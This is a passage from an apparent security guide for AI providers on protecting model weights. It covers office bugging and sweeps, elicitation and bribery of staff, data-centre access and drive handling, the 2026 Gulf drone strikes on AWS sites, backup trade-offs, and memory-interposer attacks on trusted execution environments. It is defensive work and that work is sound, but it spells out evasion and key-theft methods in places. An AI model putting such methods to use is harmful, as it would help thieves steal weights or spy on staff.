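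Repair crews and delivery drivers need the same treatment, because they have a good excuse for carrying tools and looking behind furniture. If a technician arrives to fix a television that nobody has reported broken, the receptionist should ask the facilities team who ordered the work. Cleaners usually work when nobody can escort them, so a provider can have its most sensitive rooms cleaned during the day, with an employee present.

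Visitor rules would not have kept Alfozan out of the OpenAI building, because he worked there.

### Badges and tailgating

Tailgating means entering a controlled area by following someone who is authorised. It works because most people are polite, and somebody will hold the door for an intruder carrying boxes.

Asking staff to challenge strangers helps a little, but it relies on an awkward conversation at a busy entrance. Turnstiles that admit one person per badge are more reliable. For the most sensitive areas, a provider can use a small booth with two doors, where the second opens only after the first has closed and a sensor confirms that only one person is inside. A provider can test its entrances by hiring a stranger to try to follow staff in and counting how often the stranger succeeds.

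Attackers can also copy some badges. Many older cards transmit the same number to every reader, so someone with a concealed reader in a crowded lift may be able to copy it onto a blank card. Newer cards prove that they hold a secret by answering a fresh challenge each time, much as a passkey does. Neither kind shows who is carrying the card, as the badge allegation against Linwei Ding illustrates. Showing a guard the cardholder's photograph at each scan makes a borrowed badge riskier to use.

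### Dividing the building into zones

An office can have four zones: a public area with the reception desk, general offices, team areas, and a few restricted rooms. Each inner door needs its own short access list. An engineer's badge should open her team's area but not the finance department or the executive meeting rooms.

Conference rooms where leaders discuss unreleased research belong in the strictest security zone along with server rooms, because the secrets discussed there can be as valuable as many of the company's files. A badge lock on such a room records each refused attempt to enter, and the system can alert security after the second or third. Camera footage of someone in a corridor rarely prompts such an alert, because people walk along corridors all day.

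A camera inside the room can also film a whiteboard or a confidential slide. A provider can aim it at the door and the equipment, switch off its microphone and close a shutter over the lens during meetings. The provider should also limit what ordinary staff can learn from calendars and workplace assistants. An engineer looking for a free room needs to know which rooms are booked, but not that the chief executive is meeting a foreign delegation in one of them.

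### USB ports and unknown devices

A recorder like the one at OpenAI could draw power from a television's USB port and save sound to its own card, so it would not be stopped by configuring laptops to reject USB storage, as many companies do. A provider can cover unused ports, mount screens in locked frames, or cut power to the equipment when nobody has booked the room. These measures remove a convenient hiding place, though an attacker can still tape a battery-powered recorder under the table.

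A ban on storage devices does not stop the malicious charging cable described earlier, because the cable identifies itself to the computer as a keyboard. Laptops should therefore block any new keyboard until the user or an administrator approves it.

Staff also need to know what to do when they find an unfamiliar device. They should not plug it into a computer to see what is on it. If it is already plugged into a wall or a television, they should leave it there, stop discussing anything sensitive, and call security from another room. They should not mention the device while they are near it, because it may contain a microphone and the remark could warn whoever is listening.

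Security staff can then photograph the device and decide with lawyers and the police whether to remove it or wait for its owner. Waiting may identify them, as the footage of 5 October may have done. Meanwhile, the company has to move its meetings elsewhere without making the change obvious.

### Searching for hidden microphones

A common way to look for a hidden microphone is to scan the room for radio signals. The searcher uses a receiver that displays the strength of signals across a wide range of frequencies, and looks for any that do not come from the office's own equipment. This can find a microphone that is broadcasting during the scan.

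A recorder that saves sound to a memory card for its owner to collect later does not transmit the sound, so a radio scan may find nothing even from half a metre away. The recorder's circuits do give off faint stray signals, but the television and laptops in an office give off much more.

Some devices record all day and transmit for a few seconds at night, so an afternoon scan would miss them too. The OpenAI prompts allegedly covered Wi-Fi and remote access, so the builder may have wanted to collect recordings without returning to the room, but the published accounts don't establish that the hidden recorder ever transmitted. If it had used Wi-Fi, its signal would have been one among hundreds. A provider can look for such a device by comparing every Wi-Fi device in range with a list of those it owns.

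A silent recorder with a 32-gigabyte card could hold about 2,200 hours of speech, or three months of continuous sound, because speech compressed to 32 kilobits per second takes up about 14 megabytes an hour. A recorder that starts only when someone speaks would last longer. If it draws power from a USB port, it doesn't need a battery.

Searchers can use a non-linear junction detector to find electronics that are not transmitting. It sends out a radio signal and detects echoes at multiples of the original frequency, which the semiconductors in electronic parts produce even without power. It works well on a sofa or a plasterboard wall, but much less well on a television, which is full of its own semiconductors. Plugging a recorder into a television therefore also hides it from this detector.

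The remaining method is visual inspection. Someone who knows the room compares it with photographs of how it should look, looks behind and under things, and checks the numbered seals on equipment cases. This costs little, so a provider can do it often. If checks take place every T days and each has an independent chance p of finding a hidden recorder, the recorder stays undiscovered for an average of T/2 + T(1 − p)/p days. The first term is the average wait for the first check, and the second adds a full interval for every miss.

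In a hypothetical example, a specialist who searches every 91 days and finds 95 per cent of devices would leave a recorder in place for about 50 days on average. A daily search that finds only 30 per cent would leave it for about three days. These figures assume that each search is independent, but someone who never opens a television's case will never find a recorder inside it. A provider with valuable secrets should therefore use both methods, and vary the time of the searches so that an employee cannot remove a device beforehand and put it back afterwards.

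### Soundproofing, screens and whiteboards

Soundproofing helps keep people outside a room from overhearing a meeting, but it doesn't stop a recorder inside, so the room has to be searched first. If gaps make up just 1 per cent of a wall's area, about 1 per cent of the sound energy gets through them, so the wall can reduce sound by only about 20 decibels, however thick the rest of it is. Sealing the door and the air ducts may therefore help more than building a heavier wall. Speakers that play steady noise outside the room can mask any sound that still escapes.

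For the most sensitive discussions, participants can leave phones and smartwatches outside, since these contain microphones. The host should also check for meeting software that transcribes automatically, because software that emails a transcript to everyone invited may accidentally spread a secret further than a hidden recorder would.

OpenAI tells staff to wipe whiteboards after use, in case kitchen or cleaning staff are compromised, and to use screen protectors on public transport, according to people quoted in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint. These protectors darken the display for anyone looking from the side, but a passenger directly behind the user can still read it, so employees should leave confidential work until after the journey. In the office, desks and boards should face away from windows and glass corridors. Signals that leak from the computers themselves require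 a different kind of shielding.

### Elicitation, bribery and romance

A spy who cannot get into the building can try elicitation, which means drawing out information in conversation, with employees outside work. OpenAI's training includes a scenario in which a spy who regularly brings a child to a San Francisco playground befriends an employee there and asks about work while making small talk.

Spies can draw out confidential information in casual conversation because no single question looks improper. A skilled spy may ask no questions and instead say something slightly wrong, such as "I heard you dropped the bigger model because the chips kept failing." Many engineers would want to correct this. One who replies "No, we fixed that in June" has confirmed that the model exists, that the chips did fail, and roughly when the work resumed. She may not realize she revealed anything important.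 If two of her colleagues make similar remarks to other friendly strangers, the spies can combine the answers.

An employee can be friendly without discussing projects, for example by saying, "I can't talk about work, but how old is your son?" Someone who only wants to chat will accept the change of subject. If the person keeps returning to chips or release dates, the employee has reason to report the conversation.

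Bribery can start with a payment that looks legitimate. A stranger might offer a researcher $500 for an hour of general advice about the AI industry, then ask for a second call on a narrower topic. By the third call the researcher has accepted money several times and may be afraid to explain it. Requiring staff to clear any paid advice beforehand gives them an easy reason to refuse the first offer. Some payments are much larger. In 2022 a US jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia, and prosecutors said he received hundreds of thousands of dollars for private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom.

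Job offers are hard to judge because a foreign official who tries to recruit an AI engineer may only want a good engineer. The contacts alleged in the Alfozan case do not show any other motive. Employees should be free to listen to offers, but should tell security if a recruiter asks about their current work or wants documents as proof of skill.

The briefings also cover agents who use sex or romance to get close to a target. In one story that OpenAI tells its staff, foreign spies sent a blond woman with champagne to a US diplomat's hotel room in Russia. When he declined, they sent a red-haired woman, and then a young man. Staff should report the first approach even if they refuse it, because a different one may follow. A romantic approach may take months and look like an ordinary relationship. Security teams should not police employees' private lives, but they can describe warning signs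 to them, such as a new partner who wants to see a work laptop or asks for help with a "research project".

#### How common such approaches are

The briefings do not show how often any of this happens. OpenAI used the scenarios to make employees more alert, and the report does not include the number of real approaches to OpenAI staff. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings, which shows that the companies share the concern but does not measure the danger.

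Randy Watt, a security consultant quoted in the same report, said that catching one person means "there are half a dozen out there". He offered no data for this, and his firm sells security assessments. A provider can gather better evidence by recording each reported approach, what the stranger wanted and whether anyone could confirm the stranger's identity. These records will still miss approaches that nobody noticed, and will include some innocent ones, such as a lonely parent starting a conversation at a playground.

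### What to do after an approach

An employee who suspects a social engineering attempt should politely end the conversation without confronting the person. She should not play along to learn more, because an amateur who tries to outwit a professional is likely to give something away. As soon as she can, she should write down the name and contact details the person gave, what they asked and what she told them. She should keep any messages and report the contact to the security team the same day, preferably by phone or in person in case someone is reading her email.

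The security team then decides whether to warn other staff or contact the police or a counter-intelligence agency. It should also tell the employee what to do if the person gets in touch again. One report of a curious parent means little, but three reports about the same parent from different employees deserve attention, and the team can notice that pattern only if all three employees speak up.

As with phishing, staff are more likely to report an approach if they don't fear being punished. The person with the most useful information may have had too much to drink at a conference, started an affair or accepted a consulting fee. A provider should therefore promise in writing not to punish anyone for being approached, or for an honest mistake that they report promptly. The promise cannot cover someone who knowingly sold secrets, and saying so makes the rest of it more credible.

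The same promise has to cover a foreign engineer who reports a call from an official in her home country. The company may need to restrict her access temporarily, but it should explain why, set a date for reviewing the decision, and protect her pay and standing.

### Threats of violence

RAND warns that even minor criminals can threaten employees and their families to gain access. Other people may want nothing from the company but threaten staff because they hate it or fear what it is building. Staff need partly different protection against each group.

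Limits on access help deter attackers who threaten employees. If no employee can export model weights alone, attackers gain less by threatening one, provided that they know about the rule. A provider can therefore say publicly that it requires two approvals, without naming the approvers. Employees should also know that they may hand over a laptop or password if someone threatens them, and that the company will deal with the consequences. Some systems accept a duress code, a second PIN that appears to work normally but silently alerts security.

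The main protection against someone who only wants to hurt people is to notice threats early, because access rules won't deter them. Staff should report every threatening message, letter or call to one team, keep the original and avoid replying. In an emergency they should call the police first. A trained assessor then looks for signs that the sender is preparing an attack. "I hope your company fails" is angry, but a message that names an employee's street and the time she leaves for work shows that someone has been watching her. The team should also compare messages sent to different employees, because the same person may have written mild ones to five people and a specific one to a sixth.

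The cheapest way to protect staff at home is to make their addresses harder to find. A provider can pay a service to remove the addresses from websites that sell personal information, and repeat this regularly because the listings come back. Better locks, outdoor lighting and an alarm help against someone who already knows the address. Family members need to know whom to call and what not to post. Guards are expensive and intrusive, and most employees will never need them. The company should assign them by assessed risk rather than rank alone, since a researcher whose name is attached to an unpopular decision may face more danger than a little-known vice-president.

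Employees who travel should give their itinerary to the security team and keep it off social media until they return. They should carry a laptop that holds only what the trip requires, and keep it with them, because hotel staff can open most room safes. In high-risk countries, they can agree on a daily check-in and a plan for a missed one.

OpenAI tells employees to avoid wearing its logo outside the office. This costs nothing and makes it harder for a stranger in a café to identify an employee to question, follow or attack. The same precaution applies to laptop stickers, conference lanyards and badges worn at lunch. These measures do little for a recognizable chief executive or against an attacker who watches who leaves the office.

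## Controlling data-centre sites, equipment and storage media

Data centres have to admit technicians with tools to fix failed drives, worn fans and leaking cooling pipes, and these technicians often work for a contractor. An attacker who can pass as one of them, or bribe one, can get physical access to the machines that hold the model weights.

Large cloud operators publish accounts of how they control such visits. This section uses Microsoft's account as its example of ordinary practice because it covers the whole route from the fence to the server and out again. The account describes intended practice and gives no figures on how often the controls fail. For stricter controls, the section uses the draft SL5 standard.

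### From the fence to the server

Suppose a technician comes to replace a failed drive.

1. Approved visit. A manager approves the request in a ticketing system before he arrives, for a limited time. Amazon's cloud division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), also makes each request name the layer of the building the person needs, according to AWS's *Data Center Controls*. This keeps out anyone who turns up with a toolbox and a story. It fails if an attacker can obtain a genuine ticket, perhaps through a contractor's hijacked email account, so the manager should first confirm that a machine really has a fault.
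2. Fence and identity check. A tall fence leads everyone to a guarded entrance, and staff check the technician's identity document against the approved request. The fence slows an intruder, while the cameras along it only show that he is there. A good forgery can defeat the identity check, and a real technician who has taken a bribe passes it honestly.
3. Two-door entry chamber. As in a high-security office, a booth with two interlocking doors prevents tailgating. The SL5 draft requires such a chamber at every entry and exit of its restricted zones. Microsoft's account mentions badges and biometric checks but no chamber. AWS describes alarms on doors that someone forces or holds open, which detect a follower without stopping him. Any door must also let people out in a fire, so an attacker may set off the fire alarm, and guards need to watch the emergency exits when it sounds.
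4. Zone access. A regular technician's badge opens only the approved parts of the building, which prevents him from wandering from the cooling plant into the server hall. A visitor's badge opens nothing. Forgotten permissions are the weak point. Microsoft reviews access every quarter, so an unnecessary permission could last about three months.
5. Escort. An employee or approved representative stays with each visitor. She can stop a wrong move if she recognises it, and otherwise she is only a witness. An escort who is minding three visitors, or who can't tell a drive from a network card, adds little.
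6. Locked rack. An electronic cabinet releases a key only to someone whose badge matches it, and keys may not leave the site. The lock keeps the technician away from other racks, but an open rack may expose dozens of servers besides the faulty one.
7. Work order. The order names the server and the serial number of the failed drive, and the escort compares both before he removes anything. This prevents honest mistakes and exposes a crude theft. A corrupt planner can still put a healthy drive on the order.
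8. Recorded work. Cameras film the front and back of every rack, and Microsoft keeps recordings for at least 90 days unless local law requires otherwise. Filming may deter a thief but does not stop one. If the provider finds a planted device five months later, the footage of its installation may be gone. Photographs of the server before and after each repair take up little space, so the provider can keep them for years.
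9. Exit search. Everyone passes through full-body metal screening on the way in and again on the way out. This should catch a full-size drive. A memory card the size of a fingernail contains very little metal, and a device left behind in the rack never reaches the exit.

A bribed technician with a real job to do passes the first four steps without lying. The provider then depends on the escort and the work order to catch him, which is a good reason to choose escorts who understand the equipment.

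### The SL5 draft's restricted zones

Thiergart and colleagues divide a site into Red Zones, where staff may store or process protected information, and Black Zones, which have no network path to that information. They base the Red Zones on the US government's construction rules for rooms where officials handle its most secret intelligence.

| | Microsoft's published practice | SL5 draft, Red Zones |
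|---|---|---|
| Unescorted entry | People with an approved need, for a limited time | Only custodians of model weights, with at least two present |
| Everyone else | Escort by an employee or approved representative | Continuous escort by a custodian, who logs all activities |
| Devices | Approved devices only | No wireless devices, and no video-conferencing equipment, cameras or microphones |
| Outer shell | Fence, guards and a staffed entrance | Unbroken walls, floor and ceiling, normally without windows |
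| Response to alarms | Staff respond day and night; no published time limit | 5 minutes for material in the open, 15 for material in approved locked containers |

A running server cannot sit in a locked safe, so the five-minute limit is probably the relevant one. Even that may be too slow, because an intruder who trips a sensor, then takes two minutes to cut through a wall, one to pull out a drive and one to leave, will be gone before the guards arrive. The barriers behind the first sensor have to delay an intruder for longer than the guards take to respond, which a site can test by timing both.

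The rule on custodians is expensive to staff. If a hall needs people inside around the clock, having two custodians there at a time takes 336 working hours a week, or nine people on 40-hour weeks, without allowing for holidays. This makes it harder to keep the group of custodians small. A laboratory can reduce the number of custodians it needs by diagnosing faults remotely and leaving failed drives in place until a scheduled repair day.

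The draft's ban on cameras is aimed at conferencing equipment and leaves unclear whether security cameras may film the racks. Allowing wired cameras that store their footage inside the zone would be a reasonable compromise, since recordings are one of the few checks on a pair of dishonest custodians.

The draft also allows a laboratory's own chief security officer to certify its buildings, but leaves open whether this gives meaningful assurance compared with government accreditation. A security officer who has promised the board a finished site by a set date has a reason to pass it. An outside inspector would cost little compared with the building.

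### The life of a storage drive

A single drive can hold a complete copy of a model, so a provider needs to track every drive from delivery to destruction.

When a drive arrives, someone other than the buyer should check its serial number against the order and enter it in the inventory. AWS records the owner, location, status and maintenance history of its equipment. Such records are useful only if somebody checks them against the shelves. If a site has 10,000 drives and 2 per cent fail each year, staff remove about four a week, and one missing drive is easy to overlook. With one stocktake a year, a theft would go unnoticed for six months on average. If staff matched removals to work orders every day, they would discover most thefts the same day.

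The inventory also has to cover copies outside the data centre, because searching technicians at the exit does not protect a file if a researcher takes a copy home. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) said that some weights were still on researchers' own hardware and laptops. RAND advises storing weights on secure servers and not on local devices.

#### Encryption and where to keep the keys

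An encrypted drive can't be read without its key, so encryption protects a stolen drive only if the thief doesn't also get the key. If the server keeps the key on a second drive in the same case, the thief can take both. Storing the key in a security chip on the server's circuit board protects better against someone who steals only the drive, but if the thief takes the whole server, it may unlock the drive automatically when switched on.

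A safer design keeps the keys on a separate system in another locked room, under different administrators. The server must request its key each time it starts, and the key system responds only to machines on its list that connect from the expected place. A stolen server loses the key from its memory soon after it loses power, and the key system refuses its next request. Staff can then remove the server from the list.

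None of this protects a running machine, whose memory already holds the key. Anyone who can log in with the right permissions can read the data.

#### Repair, removal and destruction

A failed drive may not respond to an erase command, even though specialist tools can still recover its contents. The provider therefore has to encrypt each drive from first use. It should also avoid returning faulty drives to the manufacturer for the usual warranty exchange, because a replacement costs almost nothing compared with the value of the model weights.

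AWS does not let storage media leave its data centres until staff have destroyed or erased them using methods in NIST's guidance. Deleting every copy of an encrypted drive's key makes the contents unreadable, but the provider must be sure that no backup of the key survives. If a drive held model weights, it makes sense to both delete the key and shred the drive.

Drives should be shredded on site so that none leaves intact. Two people can read out each drive's serial number, watch it go into the shredder and sign the record. A contractor's certificate that gives only a total, such as "40 drives destroyed", doesn't identify the drives.

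Providers deliberately move some drives out of secure areas. The SL5 draft keeps weights inside isolated areas called Weight Enclaves, each in a single building, and forbids direct network links between them. Anything too large for an enclave's limited outgoing connection must travel on encrypted physical media, so a courier may carry a whole model. The sender should send the decryption key through a separate channel, and only after the recipient has confirmed the drive's serial number and checked that its seals are unbroken.

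### Who controls what in a rented data centre

Many AI providers rent servers from a cloud company or rent space for their own machines in somebody else's data centre. Contracts vary, but they usually divide the duties as follows.

| | Rented cloud servers | Own machines in a rented hall |
|---|---|---|
| Doors and guards | Operator | Operator; the provider may add a locked cage |
| Maintenance staff | Operator | Operator for power and cooling, provider for servers |
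| Hardware | Operator | Provider |
| Encryption keys | Provider, often through the operator's key service | Provider |
| Entry records and video | Operator | Operator, plus the provider's own records for its cage |
| Computer logs | Operator for its staff's actions, provider for its own accounts | Provider |

AWS says that its staff have no technical means of reading customer data in many of its core services, and that customers can encrypt data so that AWS cannot use the keys without their authorisation. Customers can also switch off the special roles that support staff use, and see a log of when those roles are used. These are the company's own claims, though outside auditors check parts of its operation, examining more than 2,600 requirements a year by AWS's count.

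A customer who uses the operator's key service still trusts one company with both the data and the system that protects the keys. This is adequate against a thief who steals a drive. A laboratory worried about corrupt staff at the operator, or about a government that can give the operator orders, may prefer to run its own key system elsewhere, but its models will then stop whenever that system fails.

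Another problem is that the provider and the data-centre operator hold separate records. The provider may see that a server stopped responding for nine minutes on Tuesday night, while the operator sees that someone opened the rack. Neither record is alarming unless someone compares them. The provider should ask the operator for the entry record whenever a machine that handles weights stops without explanation.

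#### What the contract should secure

The provider has no authority over the guards or cleaners in someone else's building, so it has to write its security requirements into the contract.

- Inspection. The provider or an independent inspector may visit, sometimes without warning, and may test the doors and review disposal records.
- Incident notice. The operator reports a forced door, a missing drive or an unexplained entry within a fixed time, such as 24 hours, without waiting for proof of theft. Mixpanel took 16 days to hand over the data that OpenAI needed.
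- Subcontractors. The operator names the companies whose staff enter the halls, seeks consent before adding one and binds them to the same rules. NIST's text in the SL5 draft calls for passing requirements down in this way, and the draft extends the checks to the suppliers' own suppliers.
- Staff. The contract sets the screening and escort rules for anyone who can reach the provider's racks.
- Records. The operator keeps entry logs and video for an agreed period and hands over the relevant parts on request.
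- Media. Nobody removes a drive from the site intact, and the operator reports each destruction by serial number.
- Recovery. The contract says where backups are, how soon service should return, and who decides to abandon a site.
- Departure. When the contract ends, the operator proves that it has erased or destroyed the provider's data.

A frontier laboratory that rents whole buildings can negotiate all of this. A firm of ten people will probably have to accept the standard terms, and large operators won't let every small customer tour their halls. The firm can still read the audit reports, control its own keys and choose an operator with a short notice period.

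### Drone damage in the Gulf

Locks and contracts do not keep a data centre running through an attack meant to destroy it. In the first days of March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three AWS data centres in the Gulf, after the United States and Israel attacked Iran. AWS said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain. WTOP News' *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026), an Associated Press report, quotes AWS on structural damage, power loss and, in some cases, additional water damage from firefighting. The report adds that the guards, fences and cameras at such sites are meant to keep out intruders rather than stop missiles.

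AWS groups its data centres into regions, each with at least three availability zones. Each zone has one or more data centres and is some distance from the others, so that one accident should not disable them all. Goel (2026) reported in *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes* that drone strikes seriously impaired two of the three zones in the UAE, and that customers lost or had trouble with virtual servers, storage and databases. Kahn (2026) reported outages in banking and payments. The disruption stayed mostly local, unlike earlier AWS software failures that had spread around the world.

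Recovery went much worse than the first days suggested. AWS advised customers to move to other regions, and most did. In April a second zone in Bahrain failed, taking the whole region offline. On 15 September AWS announced that it could not restore anything stored only in Bahrain or only in one particular UAE zone. The company said the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*, a Reuters report in the Times of Israel. AWS was still working on the other two UAE zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

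Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* also says cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site and that Iranian state media called it "destroyed". The AWS updates quoted in the press do not mention missiles, so the cause of the second failure is less certain than the loss.

Customers had only a few weeks between the first damage in Bahrain and the loss of the region. On 2 March the software company Kong was moving its services to the two healthy zones there, according to its *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). That is the normal response to a fire or a power fault, and it restores service quickly. In a war the same attacker may return, so moving to a healthy zone nearby is only a temporary step before leaving the region.

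MongoDB's *Impaired Cluster Operations*, a notice from a database company that runs on AWS, reports that after the loss, customers' databases in Bahrain could not be moved to another region, and customers could not restore them from backup through the normal tools. A provider should therefore keep at least one backup that it can restore without relying on the failed site.

### How strong is the case that AI data centres face sabotage?

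These accounts contain no claim that the damaged buildings held frontier weights or were used to train a frontier model. The strikes show that an attacker can disable modern data centres for more than six months, but not that anyone has specifically targeted an AI laboratory.

In a 2025 talk, Thiergart argues that rival AI laboratories could have a strong reason to sabotage each other even if they had nothing left to steal. Once AI systems do much of the work of AI research, progress could accelerate so fast that a laboratory disabled at the wrong moment never catches up. She warns especially of covert sabotage, which might make a model perform only slightly worse but waste its developer's resources for months.

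Thiergart cites no case of such an attack and no site inspection, and she says nobody knows whether the fatal delay would be days, weeks or months. The 2026 SL5 draft makes a similar argument about rivals' incentives, but she is its first author, so it isn't independent support. Her estimate that most frontier laboratories were only then completing SL2 was also informal.

A training run saves its progress regularly, so after an outage a laboratory with a second suitable site might lose a few hours of work plus the time needed to move. A laboratory with only one cluster large enough for the run has to wait for repairs, and the Gulf sites show how long that can take. The risk of a decisive blow is therefore greatest for a laboratory that concentrates its computing in one place.

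Governments and companies are responding to the danger of open attack. The UAE is revising plans for a major AI data-centre project and considering dispersed, underground and blast-resistant sites, according to The Times of Israel. Burying the servers would help protect them from drones, but the cooling equipment must release their heat above ground, where it would remain exposed.

### Separate sites, spare parts and backups

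Data centres routinely carry spare equipment. A common rule, called N+1, is to install one more unit than the site needs. A hall that needs four cooling machines has five, so it still has enough cooling if one breaks. The rule works well for random faults, but a saboteur can leave the hall short of cooling by breaking two machines, which is easier if all five stand in a row behind the same fence.

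The location of spares matters more against deliberate damage. Power lines should enter the site from different sides, and replacement pumps and control units should be kept in another building. Large transformers are often made to order, so a provider that expects to need a spare has to buy it years in advance. The SL5 draft leaves open how far separate Red Zones may share power, cooling and fire suppression. If two separately locked halls share one cooling plant, disabling that plant will stop both.

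A second site has to be far enough away to escape the same event. AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 kilometres of each other, which allows fast connections but exposed the Bahrain zones to the same war. Backups don't need a fast connection, so another country or continent may be better for them. Distance doesn't help if one administrator's account can delete every copy, so at least one backup should be offline or beyond that person's control.

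#### The price of extra copies

Each additional copy of the weights makes losing them all less likely but theft more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed in a year and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and that these events are independent. With k copies, the chance of losing them all is 0.05ᵏ, and the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

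| Copies | All destroyed | At least one stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.0% |
| 3 | 0.01% | 3.0% |
| 5 | 0.00003% | 4.9% |

The second copy removes most of the risk of loss. By the fifth, each new copy reduces that risk very little but gives thieves another site to target. Two or three well-separated copies seem about right, and three are preferable if one event could destroy two of them.

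Encryption reduces the theft risk of keeping several copies, because a thief then needs the key as well as a copy. If the thief had an independent 5 per cent chance of getting the key, the risk of a usable theft with three copies would fall from 3 per cent to about 0.15 per cent. But a provider that keeps its only key system at the main site will be unable to read its own backups if a fire destroys that system. It therefore needs copies of the keys too, in places that do not hold the weights, and ideally split so that no one person can assemble them.

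RAND recommends storing backups in secure locations and using digital signatures to verify that nobody has changed the weights. A backup site with weaker physical security than the main site is an obvious target for theft. The provider should also practise a full restoration, since an untested backup may lack a necessary file or password.

The SL5 rules protect the weights but make recovery slower. A cloud company can switch traffic to another zone automatically, but Weight Enclaves may not connect directly to each other, so a laboratory has to refresh its distant backup mainly by courier. If the courier goes once a week, a disaster can destroy up to a week of training progress, plus any made during the courier's journey. A laboratory that fears sabotage more than theft might reasonably send the courier every day.

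#### A damaged or captured site

Destruction can also make theft easier. After an explosion, the fence has gaps, the door locks have no power, and firefighters and salvage crews need to get in immediately. Some drives may survive in the rubble, and staff cannot match them all to the inventory. If the encryption keys are stored elsewhere, operators can block every key request from the site, leaving the drives of little use to anyone who finds them.

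The same applies if soldiers seize the building, as they did in Myanmar. Running machines keep their keys in memory, so the provider also needs a way to shut them down remotely. As with other emergency cut-offs, one duty officer should be able to do this alone. Permanently deleting the keys should require two people, because otherwise a mistake or an impostor on the phone could destroy the model.

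## Hardware tampering, supply chains and emanations

A provider can shut down a captured server, but a server in use has to keep running. To answer a question, the server multiplies numbers that represent the question by the model's weights, and in ordinary practice both must be unencrypted. Every server running the model therefore holds the weights in readable form, however well the provider has encrypted its drives.

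### Where a running model is exposed

A typical AI server has one or two ordinary processors (CPUs), which run the operating system, and several accelerators, which do the model's arithmetic. Most accelerators are graphics processors (GPUs). Someone who opens the case can attack the server in several places.

- Main memory consists of plug-in modules on the circuit board. The weights usually pass through it on their way from the drive to the accelerators. A device fitted between a module and its socket can record this traffic or change it.
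- Accelerator memory holds the weights for as long as the model runs. It usually sits in the same package as the chip, so there is no socket to tap, but an attacker with laboratory equipment might still reach it.
- Links between accelerators carry intermediate results, because a large model has to be spread over many chips. During training they also carry updates to the weights.
- Firmware is the low-level software that starts each chip. Someone who replaces it may be able to switch off the other protections.

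A saboteur may prefer changing the weights to reading them. If he alters a few in memory, the file on the drive stays intact, so checking that file would not reveal the change.

Processor makers offer a partial answer, the trusted execution environment, a hardware-protected area of a processor meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operator. Using such environments is called confidential computing. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that they separate three roles: a cloud company runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Intel sells two versions, SGX for single programs and TDX for whole virtual machines. AMD's version is SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA has a related system for its GPUs.

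### From start-up to decryption

Suppose a provider wants to run its model on a rented server without trusting the people who work in the building.

1. Secure start-up. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on each piece of firmware before running it. It also records a measurement of the firmware, a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the code.
2. Attestation. The chip signs these measurements with a private key and sends them to the provider's key system. A certificate from the manufacturer shows that the signing key belongs to a genuine chip.
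3. Key release. The key system compares the measurements with a list of approved ones. If they match, it sends the key for the model's weights, encrypted so that only the attested environment can read it.
4. Decryption. The environment decrypts the weights inside the processor. Whenever the processor moves data out to main memory, it encrypts the data again, so a stolen memory module should contain nothing readable.

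On an AI server, the GPU has to go through a similar process before it receives any weights.

The provider never sees the machine, so it decides whether to release the key based only on the signed statement from step 2. Anyone who copies the private signing key can produce the same statement for a computer with no protection. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) explains that the party checking the statement cannot tell that it was signed with a stolen key.

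### Three attacks on protected memory

In 2025, academic researchers published three attacks on these environments: WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that sits between the processor and a memory module. They differ in which generation of server memory they work on (DDR4 or the newer DDR5) and in what the attacker gains.

| | WireTap | Battering RAM | TEE.fail |
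|---|---|---|---|
| Environments broken | Intel SGX | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP |
| Memory | DDR4 | DDR4 | DDR5 |
| Equipment cost | Under $1,000 | About $50 | Under $1,000 |
| Access | Physical access to the server | Limited physical access to the circuit board | Physical access and control of the operating system |
| What the attacker gained | The key that signs SGX attestations | Reading and writing of SGX-protected memory; corruption or replay of encrypted memory | Intel keys for forging attestations; signing keys from an AMD-protected virtual machine |

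Teams from Georgia Tech and Purdue University built WireTap and extended it into TEE.fail. SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that WireTap extracted a key within 45 minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, gives about 15 minutes for TEE.fail. Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM.

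The low price of the equipment was a large part of the news. Five years earlier, *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues) had shown that someone watching memory traffic could learn which addresses a protected program was using. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) say in *TEE.fail* that such equipment supposedly cost around $170,000, but that they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000.

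That sum is within the budget of RAND's lowest grade of attacker, although an amateur would still need to get into the building and, for TEE.fail, change the kernel, the core of the server's operating system. The researchers could watch only one of the machine's 16 memory channels, so they used a modified kernel to put the data they wanted on that one. A bribed repair technician may have only physical access, while a dishonest data-centre operator could also have the software access needed to change the kernel.

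#### How repeated ciphertext gives data away

WireTap and TEE.fail exploit deterministic encryption, in which the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An eavesdropper who can't decrypt a value can still tell when it is written to that address again.

Suppose a clerk keeps a diary in code and writes either "paid" or "unpaid" each day. If the code for each word never changes, someone who knows what happened on two of the days can read the rest of the diary.

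Some software that signs messages has a similar weakness. It processes a secret number a few bits at a time, fetching an entry from a small table for each group of bits. If the table has 16 entries, seeing which one the software fetched reveals four bits. An attacker who identifies the entry behind each fetch can reconstruct the secret number and use it to calculate the signing key. Chuang and colleagues recovered an Intel attestation key by observing the software produce a single signature.

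This method suits data with few possible values, but it is impractical for model weights. Each encryption block covers 16 bytes, enough for eight two-byte weights, which have far too many possible combinations for a dictionary. An attacker who wants the weights would therefore do better to steal the attestation key and use it to obtain the weights from the provider.

#### How Battering RAM redirects memory

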